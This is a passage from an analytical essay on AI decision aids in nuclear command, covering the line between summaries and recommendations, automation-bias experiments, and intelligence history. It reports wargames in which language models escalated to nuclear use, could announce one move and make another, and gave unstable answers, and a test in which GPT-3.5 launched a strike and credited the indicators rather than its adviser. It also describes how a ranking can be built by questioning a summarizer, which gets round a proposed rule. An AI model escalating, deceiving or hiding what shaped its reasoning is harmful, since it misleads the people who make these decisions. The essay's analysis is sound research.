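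The equivalence between reports and recommendations assumes that wording makes no difference. A perfectly rational leader uses each message only to judge how likely the danger is, so "the launchers have left their barracks" and "raise the alert" have the same effect if they arrive in the same crises. But a real president might obey the instruction without thinking, or resent it and ask who disagrees. If people react differently to advice and to facts, a ban on recommendations could still be useful, for psychological reasons that the mathematics leaves out.

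## Forecasts and option lists between summary and recommendation

The proposed rule doesn't mention forecasts or lists of options, which fall between summary and recommendation. A model that predicts an adversary's next move or names three possible responses does some of the reader's work without telling anybody what to do. The table shows how much work each kind of output leaves for the reader. In the example, country X may attack an American bomber base this week.

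| Output | Example | What the reader still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 10% chance that X will attack" | Possible responses, X's reaction to each, and a judgement of the results |
| Forecast of a reaction | "If the bombers disperse, the chance rises to 15%" | Other responses to compare, and a judgement of the results |
| Option list | "Wait, disperse the bombers or send an envoy" | The likely results of each option, and a judgement of them |
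| Options with consequences | The same list, with the chance of an attack beside each option | A judgement of the results |
| Ranking | The same list, with the envoy first | Agreement or disagreement with the order |
| Endorsement | "Send an envoy" | Agreement or disagreement |

Even the plain forecast depends on an assumption about American behaviour, because X will react to what the United States does. "A 10% chance" normally means 10% if the United States changes nothing, so the forecast already gives the result of one option, waiting.

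An option list differs in kind from a forecast because it contains no predictions. It influences officials mainly through what it leaves out. If the list included only waiting and dispersing the bombers, officials would have to think of the envoy themselves, in whatever time they had. A list of options with their consequences falls under both the analysis and action selection stages of the four-stage model.

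Nuclear headquarters already have software that produces option lists. Saltini and colleagues describe programs at centres like STRATCOM and NORAD that quickly present leaders with options and consequences, and tools that let commanders run "what-if" scenarios in real time. They write that modernization programmes are exploring AI that would suggest courses of action. They infer some of this from public documents.

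### How a fixed aim turns predictions into advice

Decision theory separates what the model contributes from what the reader contributes. The value of an action a is:

value(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the United States takes action a, V(o) is how good or bad o would be, and the sum is over all outcomes. A model that lists options with their consequences supplies the actions and probabilities but leaves V to the reader.

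Suppose that the base has 50 bombers. An attack would destroy all of them if they had stayed and ten if they had dispersed.

| Option | Chance of attack | Bombers lost if X attacks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Disperse the bombers | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Send an envoy | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |

Sending the envoy is the better choice for officials who mainly want to prevent an attack, and dispersing the bombers is better for those who mainly want to save them. The table doesn't show which option is better until somebody chooses an aim. But if the president has already said "prevent an attack", V is settled and the reader only has to find the smallest number in a column, so printing "recommended" beside the envoy would add nothing.

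Everyday advice is often phrased as a statement of fact. *Thinking Together* (Habgood-Coote, 2024), a philosophical account of advising, gives the example "Watering your seedlings helps them to root". A gardener who wants the seedlings to root will take this as advice to water them. Habgood-Coote argues that advice is characteristically tied to the recipient's wishes and goals, which is why the adviser often doesn't need to mention them.

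### A proposal to predict China's reactions

Robert Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models and other AI to predict how adversaries would respond to American actions. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. In his main example, the United States is at war with China, and planners are considering whether to destroy a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model might predict these responses:

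- a 68% chance of large-scale conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan
- a 20% chance that China does nothing
- a 10% chance that China destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon
- a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii

Peters invented the figures to illustrate the idea. They include no recommendation, and a planner would need more information to use them, especially the chance that China would use nuclear weapons if the United States did not strike. If that chance was already 11%, the attack on Hainan would add one percentage point, but if it was 1%, the attack would add eleven. The wording also matters, because the same forecast can be described as "an 88% chance that China does not use nuclear weapons" or "about a one in eight chance of a nuclear attack on American territory".

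His other example goes much further. China has used nuclear weapons first, and the president orders a nuclear strike in reply that does not escalate the conflict and ideally calms it. The commander gives the model several strike options. It calculates which one "would most likely terminate the conflict" and which is most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

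| Strike option | Chance of ending the conflict | Chance of a full-scale nuclear response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 55% | 8% |
| C | 60% | 20% |

B is better than A on both counts, so the commander can discard A. Compared with B, C adds 5 percentage points to the chance of ending the conflict and 12 to the chance of a full-scale nuclear response. The commander should choose C only if ending the conflict matters more than 2.4 times as much as avoiding that response (12 divided by 5). Hardly anyone would weigh them that way, so the table leads the commander to B almost as surely as a recommendation would. A model that reported only which option was most likely to end the conflict would lead the commander to C, so Peters is right to ask for both calculations.

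His defence is that commanders would treat the model's output as "a single input" and that people should never give up authority over courses of action or targets. People would then make the decision, but the model may still have made a recommendation. A general who advises the president is making a recommendation, even though the advice is only one input and the president is free to ignore it.

Peters's better argument is that somebody has to predict China's reaction anyway. Human planners do it now, and he thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts better than they do. A written table of probabilities also gives critics something specific to challenge, which a commander's hunch does not.

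Nobody can test whether AI predicts better, because there have been too few nuclear crises. Peters himself describes nuclear strategy as concerned with "extreme and largely unprecedented contingencies". Somebody would also have to enter China's assumed objectives and how much each side has at stake into his model. A different assumption about China's objectives could produce a different table, and the commander would see only the percentages in it.

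The nearest test is a simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models played rival national leaders in 21 nuclear crises and predicted each other's next move on every turn. Payne scored moves on a scale where 450 is the first use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the average error was 85 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini 3 Flash. Payne considers these predictions generally accurate.

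Some predictions failed badly when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would not use nuclear weapons on the next. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, then predicted only another threat.

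These models were predicting other models, so their errors are weak evidence of how well they would predict Chinese leaders. But a forecast that works until the opponent changes its behaviour would be least useful in the crises Peters has in mind.

### A ban on AI in nuclear targeting

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, would forbid Peters's second use. He told a gathering of Nobel laureates in Italy in July 2026 that governments should not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or for "adaptive nuclear targeting" once a nuclear war has begun. Adaptive targeting means revising the list of targets as new intelligence arrives. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help by ranking targets according to threat, strategic importance and position, while officers review the changes. Kimball fears that a president with little time would receive a list of countermoves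 devised by algorithms and accept it out of automation bias.

Kimball would ban software based on its purpose, whereas the proposed rule restricts what its output can contain. Kimball would exclude any software that helps choose nuclear targets, whether it names one target, ranks ten or only predicts the effects of hitting each. This avoids arguments about whether a table of consequences is a recommendation. It would also stop a model from listing targets without ranking them, which the proposed rule allows if read literally.

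But the ban would not cover the Hainan example, because the weapons there are conventional. A model could still give planners an estimate that the strike carried a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation, and they might decide whether to strike based on that estimate. Kimball is also concerned more broadly that AI could create false confidence in the information leaders receive, but a ban on targeting software would not address that.

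Kimball's position is stronger on the choice of nuclear targets. The benefit Peters expects depends on the model's predictions being accurate, which nobody can check, and a commander who has minutes to choose a strike is unlikely to question the model's assumptions. Peters's case is better for peacetime planning, when staff have time to compare the model's predictions with those of China specialists, change the assumptions, and run the model again.

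### Stating a fact to urge an action

A single sentence can also combine information and advice. "The bombers need 40 minutes to disperse" is a fact about aircraft, but if the line above it says that X could attack in an hour, the reader can work out that the order has to go out within 20 minutes.

In *Indirect speech acts* (1979), the philosopher John Searle described how speakers can mean what they say and also mean something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" makes a statement, but mainly to make a request. In another example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a person who tells you that you are standing on their foot is normally also demanding that you move.

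According to the encyclopedia, such a remark counts as a request only if the speaker intends it as one and the listener can recognize that intention. The philosopher Rod Bertolet is more sceptical and argues that the speaker has only given a clue to what they want. On both views, the extra meaning comes from the speaker's state of mind. This is a problem for a rule about machines, because people disagree about whether a language model has intentions. If it has none, then on this theory it can never recommend anything indirectly, and a ban on recommendations would never apply to the line about the bombers.

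The officer who reads that line may still react to it. People work out what a remark means partly by inferring why someone made it. If a human aide with only one page to fill includes the time the bombers need, the aide probably thinks someone should consider moving them. A model may have included the sentence only because it came near the top of a cable, so the officer could sense an urgency that nobody meant to convey.

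A rule could avoid the question of intention by relying on what a reasonable reader would take from the text. That would depend on the context. The same sentence would be harmless as a reply to "How long do the bombers need?" but close to a warning at the top of an unrequested summary.

The form of the sentence is not much help either, because advice can be a statement, a command or a question, according to teaching material from Indiana University. Habgood-Coote argues that a person can advise entirely by asking questions. In his example, Fred wonders whether to stay with his partner after moving away, and a friend helps him only by asking about the relationship and about ways to manage the distance. A model could similarly output the question "Would the bombers survive if X fired first?" for an officer to read. The question would lead the officer to think about dispersing the bombers, even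 though it states no fact and proposes no action.

However, some useful facts contain no hidden advice. Habgood-Coote separates advising someone *that* something is true from advising them *to* do something, and notes that a financial adviser can explain facts relevant to an investment without hinting at where to put the money. A briefing can do this too. If it gave how long the bombers need, how long an envoy needs and the drawbacks of waiting, the reader would have less reason to think that one of these options was the intended choice.

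### Getting a ranking out of a summarizer

An officer can also build a recommendation from answers that don't recommend anything. Suppose a tool only summarizes documents and answers questions about them. The officer asks three separate questions about what X did in earlier crises: after the United States dispersed its bombers, after it sent an envoy, and after it waited. The tool answers each one by summarizing old reports. The officer then asks which of the three US actions was followed by the least military activity, and the tool answers that it was sending an envoy.

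That answer is also a statement about the files, but the officer now has a preferred option. Asking the same question about the other two would complete the ranking. Four options make six pairs, so six such questions are always enough. A reviewer who checked each answer separately would find nothing that breaks the rule.

The model decided which past crises were similar enough to include, and "least military activity" may reflect the kind of crisis in which presidents sent envoys, not the effect of sending them. Arguably nothing has gone wrong, since the officer chose the options and the measure, and a good archivist might have answered the same questions. But an official who later hears that "the record favours an envoy" can't tell how the crises were selected or that the envoys may not have reduced military activity.

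Commercial products make this step easy. NDTV, citing Wired, describes demonstrations of software from the defence contractor Palantir that connects models such as Claude to military data through a chat window. In one, the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity, and the analyst asks the chatbot about it. The demonstrations suggest that analysts could use the same software to review intelligence and to generate possible battlefield plans. They don't show that nuclear staff use it this way.

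### What models choose when asked to decide

Researchers have also tested models at the top of the scale, where they are told to make the decision. In Payne's simulation, each model led a fictional nuclear superpower, and both sides chose their moves at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one move but make another.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and a model threatened a strategic strike in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of those wars came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

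*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models single questions instead of running a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country was deciding and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

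The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Threats and use together averaged 31% when North Korea was deciding and 10% when the United States was, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

The results of 95% and less than 2% differ partly because they measure different things. Payne's figure is the share of games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of games that long would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models and from the set-up, since Payne's players were trying to win against an opponent who was also escalating.

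The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) criticizes studies like Payne's for assuming that political leaders would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. The criticism is plausible for presidents, but it is less reassuring about Peters's proposal, in which commanders consult the model and a president may hear only their conclusion.

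The most worrying result for anyone who wants a model to rank options is that the answers were unstable. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once would see only one answer and have no reason to suspect that the next might differ.

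Neither study measures slant in summaries. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so the models never chose which facts a reader would see. The models chose actions, and a model that always picks "no escalation" could still write a slanted summary, for example by reporting the flash near X's launchers and leaving out the sensor's fault. Jensen and colleagues also say that their multiple-choice format does not approximate real use and that they have no human answers for comparison.

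Measuring slant would require a different experiment. Researchers could give the same models the six reports about X and record which facts each summary kept. They could then check whether the models that chose nuclear options most often also wrote the most alarming summaries. Without such a test, an agency can't use a model's escalation score to decide whether to trust it to summarize the morning's cables.

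## Experiments that compare information with recommendations

In theory, a report and a recommendation can have the same effect on a perfectly rational leader. Psychologists have been testing how real people respond to each since at least 1990. In a typical experiment, volunteers work with a computer aid that is usually right. The aid only describes the situation for some volunteers, and also recommends an action for others. Eventually it makes a mistake, and the researchers count how many people act on the error.

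The experiments below mostly measure this kind of mistake, called a commission error. A summary that leaves out an important report would be more likely to cause an omission error, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't alert them.

### Pilots who followed the wrong display

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury gave people an aircraft identification task. Some participants saw the aircraft's status, some saw a recommended response, and some saw both. All three kinds of help improved performance when they were accurate. When they were wrong, performance fell least among participants who saw only the status.

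Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested 27 pilots in a flight simulator, where each flew 20 approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can feel similar but require nearly opposite responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the type of icing, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those without an aid, and the loss was greater with the command display. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) attribute the loss mainly to pilots who followed the display even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it.

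For a trained pilot, knowing that the ice is on the tail is almost the same as knowing what to do about it. The two displays therefore provided nearly the same information, and a perfectly rational pilot should have done about equally badly with either. Pilots' performance fell further with the command display, which suggests that telling people what to do has an effect beyond the information it provides.

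Rovira and colleagues (2007) extended the comparison to military command decisions. They tested one aid that only organized information and three that gave increasing help with the decision. As Manzey and colleagues describe the results, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a single best decision. This suggests that a wrong aid does less damage if it leaves more of the choice to the user, as a list of options does. A 2022 experiment with eight helicopter pilots is consistent with this. It compared a display that suggested one route with a display that showed the limits within which a route was possible, and the display that suggested a route had a significant negative effect on the pilots' choices.

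Researchers working on a decision aid for the US Navy offered an explanation. An officer who sees a status display can reason from what an aircraft is doing to whether the ship should fire. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work backwards to find out why, and may skip that step when rushed.

All of these were small experiments. With nine pilots in each group, one or two unusual people could noticeably change the result.

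### What the meta-analysis rests on

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, most of them with students. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, and an aid counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or supported a later stage. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Here a tau of 1 means that results always improved with more automation, −1 that they always got worse, and 0 that there was no trend. Tau gives the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size.

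| Outcome | Experiments with data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the aid works | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after the aid breaks down and people take over | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness, or how well people understand what is going on | 11 | −.294 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after the automation failed. Six of the experiments compared an aid that supported information analysis with one that also selected or carried out actions. In those six, tau rose to .68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that harm is most likely once automation moves from supporting information analysis to selecting actions. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation, which helps them when the automation fails.

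This finding gives only limited support to the proposed rule, which draws its line in almost the same place, because the table of results has figures on breakdowns for only two of the six experiments. Members of the meta-analysis team ran both, using engineering students and the same simulated life-support system. In one, students who had received recommended actions coped with the breakdown as well as those who had received only a diagnosis, while students whose aid had also carried out the repairs had trouble. The other experiment compared a diagnosis with an aid that carried out the repairs, and had no group that received recommendations without automatic repairs.

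Neither experiment found that a recommendation did more harm than a diagnosis. The −.90 result is evidence against letting a machine carry out the response, which hardly anyone defends for nuclear weapons. An aid that breaks down is also a poor stand-in for a bad summary, because a breakdown is much easier to notice than a misleading paragraph. The experiments with wrong advice are small, but they are better evidence for the rule.

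### When a diagnosis is enough to mislead

The life-support experiment also tested what happens when an aid is wrong and its users aren't told. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 students to look after the air in a simulated space capsule. When an alarm went off, the students had to find the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen worked without help, and the other 42 used one of three versions of an aid. The first version gave a diagnosis, the second also listed recommended actions, and the third did both and carried out the actions once the student agreed.

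The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. The readings on the screen clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. The researchers had also warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it.

| What the aid provided | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
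| Diagnosis, recommended actions and automatic repair | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong statement about the situation can mislead many people even without advice attached. The differences between the three versions were not statistically significant, but groups this small could have revealed only a very large difference, so the experiment doesn't show that recommendations are harmless.

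Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error spent longer. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of the 11 looked at the readings without taking them in. This is a problem for any procedure that relies on officers opening the sources behind a summary. The office's records could show that an officer opened all forty cables even if the officer missed the one that contradicted the summary.

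These results are hard to reconcile with those from the icing experiment, in which the type of display mattered. Time pressure may be one reason for the difference. The pilots had to control an aircraft while they decided, so they may have been more tempted to follow a ready-made instruction. The students typically took almost half a minute to deal with a fault, and they had learned in training which repair went with each diagnosis.

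### The same advice as an instruction and as a description

A much larger experiment varied the wording of an AI's output but kept its judgement the same. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read eight invented summaries of crisis hotline calls about a man in a mental health emergency and decided in each case whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might become violent.

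The researchers randomly varied whether each man was African-American or white, and whether the summary identified him as Muslim. Some participants decided without AI, while others received advice from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers deliberately biased one version by training it on just 2,000 short sentences, so that it recommended calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

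Half of the wording was prescriptive, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other half was descriptive, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". Participants were supposed to call the police only about possible violence, so the flag implied the same action as the prescriptive wording.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1.54 in the first column means the odds were 54% higher for an African-American man than for a white man, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column compares calls where the AI suggested or implied calling the police with calls where it did not. Bold marks statistically significant results.

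| Participants and advice | African-American man | Muslim man | AI pointed to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, no AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | n/a |
| Clinicians, biased instruction | **1.54** | **1.49** | **2.82** |
| Clinicians, biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, no AI | 1.10 | 0.73 | n/a |
| Non-experts, biased instruction | **1.55** | **1.72** | **3.82** |
| Non-experts, biased description | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

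The biased instructions led both groups to call the police more often on African-American and Muslim men, and the clinicians' expertise gave them little protection. When a model with the same bias only flagged a risk, it had no detectable effect on their decisions. This difference is the best evidence in favour of the rule.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look in the table. For race among clinicians, the confidence interval is 1.06 to 2.25 with the instruction and 0.76 to 1.65 with the description. These intervals overlap too much to establish that the wording made a difference. The last column is more convincing. Among clinicians, its intervals are 1.81 to 4.40 with the instruction and 0.57 to 1.33 with the description, and they don't overlap.

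The two versions also differed in how often they appeared. Participants who received instructions saw one on every call, because the model recommended either the police or medical help. Those who received descriptions saw a flag only when the model found a risk of violence. A flag that appears only sometimes may be easier to overlook, which would reduce its influence regardless of whether it states a fact or gives a command.

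Descriptions also influence people less than recommendations do when the model is right. With the unbiased model, an instruction to call the police raised clinicians' odds of doing so by a factor of 2.74, while a descriptive flag raised them by a factor of 1.57. The flag had no significant effect on non-experts. A headquarters that allowed only descriptions might therefore protect its officers from some bad advice but also benefit less from good analysis.

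Most importantly, everyone in this experiment could read about the emergency themselves. The flag was an extra line beside the full call summary, so participants who distrusted the flag still had the facts they needed. An adviser who reads a model's summary instead of forty cables has no independent account to check it against. If the summary omits the sensor's fault, careful wording in the rest of it won't make up for the omission.

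### A simulated North Korean attack

An online experiment for an undergraduate thesis more closely resembles nuclear warning. Each of its 113 participants acted as the decision-maker in five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden silence in military communications, and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. The researcher based the scenario on the experience of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false.

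Two groups also saw an assessment written by the researcher, which they believed came from a language model trained on military material. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Participants who launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
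|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made an obvious error in one of them | 9.1% |

Of the people with a reliable AI, 31.4% struck first despite the other evidence, compared with 8.8% of those without one. Given the sample size, these percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people and 3 of 34.

These figures show that people may follow a machine into a simulated nuclear attack, but not whether information is safer than advice, because the participants received both. The 67% probability alone might have persuaded them. They raised their own estimates of the danger, which suggests that the assessment affected more than their willingness to obey, but a recommendation to strike could also make the danger seem greater. Separating the two effects would require one group that saw only the probability and another that saw only the recommendation.

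The experiment also had no group that received the same warning from a human, and some of the 11 might have launched just as readily if a colonel had given it. Only 7% of participants reported expertise in nuclear security, and 9% reported a military affiliation.

The researcher gave the same task to two OpenAI models that are now old. With a reliable AI adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Without the adviser, neither launched in the fifth crisis. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 didn't mention the adviser and attributed its decision to the indicators. Newer models might do better, but a model that did this while summarizing another model's assessment would create the false corroboration that Shanahan warns about.

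### Cadets and intelligence analysts in 2025 and 2026

Most people in these experiments were not soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, sampled in 2022. The members of the public had all attended university and were aged 25 or under.

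Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw an identification by either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. This identification did not mention shooting, so it would count as information under the proposed rule.

Even so, it changed people's minds. On the easier trials, where the image contained everything they needed to check the answer, members of the public switched to a wrong AI identification in 9% of the cases analysed. Overall, the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested, while the public largely ignored that information.

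Kahn and colleagues think that military education may help explain the difference. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft, so they had less reason to change their answers. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance.

In both samples, it made little difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. If officers respond in much the same way to a colleague's recommendation, banning AI recommendations would remove one source of pressure but leave a similar one in place. A ban could still be worthwhile because a colleague is easier to question and hold responsible than a model, and because one model might advise hundreds of officers at once.

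Ignoring a machine can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that made officers more sceptical of everything a machine produced could lead to more such errors.

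Newer language models are also reaching military analysts. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an assistant for the Brazilian Air Force that searches technical manuals and answers questions with references to the source. It is close to what the proposed rule would permit, since the designers want it to retrieve and explain doctrine and leave decisions to the analyst. In a pilot test on radio waves and antennas, the assistant answered eight of ten questions correctly, the same score as the human analysts, and took 7.1 minutes compared with their average of 26.5.

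However, the four analysts in the pilot worked without the assistant. Dantas and colleagues plan a later test in which people use it. The pilot results show how much time such a tool could save, but not whether an analyst would notice that two of its ten answers were wrong.

### From a laboratory to a crisis

The experiments give a president's advisers some reason to prefer descriptions to instructions, but most tested short outputs such as a diagnosis, a flag or the label "hostile". Participants could see what the machine had contributed and compare it with the other evidence. That is harder with a fluent page about country X, which mixes the machine's choices with the facts. The closest evidence on longer text comes from the experiments on slanted summaries described earlier, in which readers shifted their opinions although nobody told them what to think.

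Opinions about nuclear strikes can shift in this way too. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans that involved no AI. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Some who were appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians came to support it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative would kill millions. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that the way survey questions present strike options strongly influences which one people choose.

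Part of this may be ordinary reasoning, since the number of deaths is a good reason to prefer one option to another. But the choice of comparison could bias a summary. Without breaking a ban on recommendations, a model could make a limited nuclear strike look merciful by comparing it with a long conventional war, or monstrous by comparing it with a ceasefire.

The effect of extreme pressure is less clear. The results from pilots fit Shanahan's expectation that it makes automation bias worse, but stress can also make people more careful. In a later experiment with the life-support system, 16 students received the aid's first wrong diagnosis during the day and 16 received it at night, after more than 20 hours awake. Seven of the daytime students accepted it, but only one of the tired students did. The tired students spent longer checking the aid and sampled more of the readings they needed,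 but their other tasks suffered. They could do this because the simulation gave them time, which a missile attack might not.

Seeing an AI fail also seems to help. In the nuclear experiment, one obvious error by the AI brought launches almost back to the level without it. Manzey and colleagues likewise conclude that failures affect people's reliance on an aid more strongly than successes do. A headquarters could therefore plant misleading summaries in its exercises and show officers afterwards what they had missed. Officers would rarely learn this from ordinary work. Participants in the nuclear experiment found out within minutes whether North Korea had launched, but an officer may never find out that a summary left out an important cable.

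The experiments also tested people working alone, whereas a president hears from several advisers who may disagree. Having several advisers could help, unless they had all read the same model's summary.

A desk officer preparing a briefing with the cables open beside the summary is in much the same position as the clinicians who could read about the emergency for themselves, so replacing an instruction with a description might well protect that officer's judgement. A president with ten minutes and no cables to read would get little protection from a description if its facts were wrong.

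## Rules in intelligence and medicine that separate informing from advising

An experiment lasting an hour or two can show how people react to a description or an instruction, but not how a profession fares after years under a rule that separates informing from advising. American intelligence agencies have long expected their analysts to inform policy without arguing for it. Since 2016, US law has also distinguished between types of software that help doctors make decisions, though it draws the line in a different place.

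### Why Sherman Kent kept analysts away from policy

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, ran a research division in America's wartime intelligence service. He resigned from the State Department in 1946 after it split his researchers among the offices that made policy. His 1949 book is probably the most influential ever written on US intelligence analysis, according to Davis in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*.

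Kent thought an analyst should stand behind policymakers "with the book open at the right page" and point out facts they were neglecting. The analyst could also "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice", but only if asked. Kent would therefore have allowed a list of options with their consequences, while the proposed nuclear rule leaves unclear whether such a list is allowed.

Kent worried mainly about policymakers influencing analysts, and less about the reverse. He thought analysts who worked for a policymaker would slant their findings to suit the boss. He believed good administration could solve the other problems of working too closely, such as bosses who wasted analysts' time on trivial questions, but he saw no cure for slanted analysis. He thought it even more dangerous for analysts to be too distant from policymakers, because they can't help people whose aims they don't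 know. So he proposed keeping the two groups in separate organizations that stayed in constant contact.

A ban on recommendations would not stop an official's loaded request from slanting a language model's answer in the same way.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who also taught at Yale, attacked the book in a review the same year. He complained that Kent treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which intelligence officers only had to read out. Kendall wanted them to identify what the United States could change. He thought they should explain which factors would decide whether General de Gaulle took power, and how outsiders could affect them, instead of predicting that he would take power in six months. He also objected that analysts could never discuss alternative American policies, since these counted as domestic matters. This is a weakness in Kent's scheme,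 because an adversary's next move often depends on what the United States does.

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, revived much of Kendall's argument. He said that CIA analysts knew how every government worked except their own. He wanted every assessment to explain its implications for US policy, and preferably to highlight an opportunity or a threat. Davis was then teaching experienced analysts, who regularly cited Kent against him, but over the following years they wrote many more memos at policymakers' request. Davis thinks the two approaches are compatible, and that an analyst could even spend a day or a week helping to draft policy, as long as nobody presented the result as intelligence.

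### "Comrades" or "boats" in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the USS Maddox, in the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats that attack as beyond doubt. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, which almost certainly never happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam in response to the report, and Congress soon authorized him to use force in the region.

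A few sailors reported torpedo tracks and lights, but pilots overhead could clearly see the destroyers and their wakes and saw no torpedo boats. The commander of the two ships doubted many of the radar and sonar contacts and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning.

Intercepted North Vietnamese messages seemed to settle the question. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, had field stations at Phu Bai in South Vietnam and San Miguel in the Philippines. Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, concluded in 2001 that the agency had mishandled the intercepts. *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006) defends that conclusion and describes several messages that different offices interpreted differently.

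| Message | Reading that supported a second attack | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before the supposed attack | An order to attack (Phu Bai) | Instructions for refuelling two torpedo boats (San Miguel) |
| A report of losses | Two boats lost (NSA headquarters) | Two comrades lost (San Miguel) |
| A message about a clash | A boat or unit "had met the enemy" (NSA headquarters) | What to do on meeting the enemy (San Miguel) |

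The Vietnamese words for "comrade" and "boat" are *dong chi* and *tau*, and Hanyok sees no reasonable way to confuse them. A few hours after issuing its warning, Phu Bai undermined it by reporting that the boats had engine trouble and were involved in a tow to another port. NSA analysts then suggested, with no supporting intercept, that unidentified craft from a base about seventy miles away had carried out the attack.

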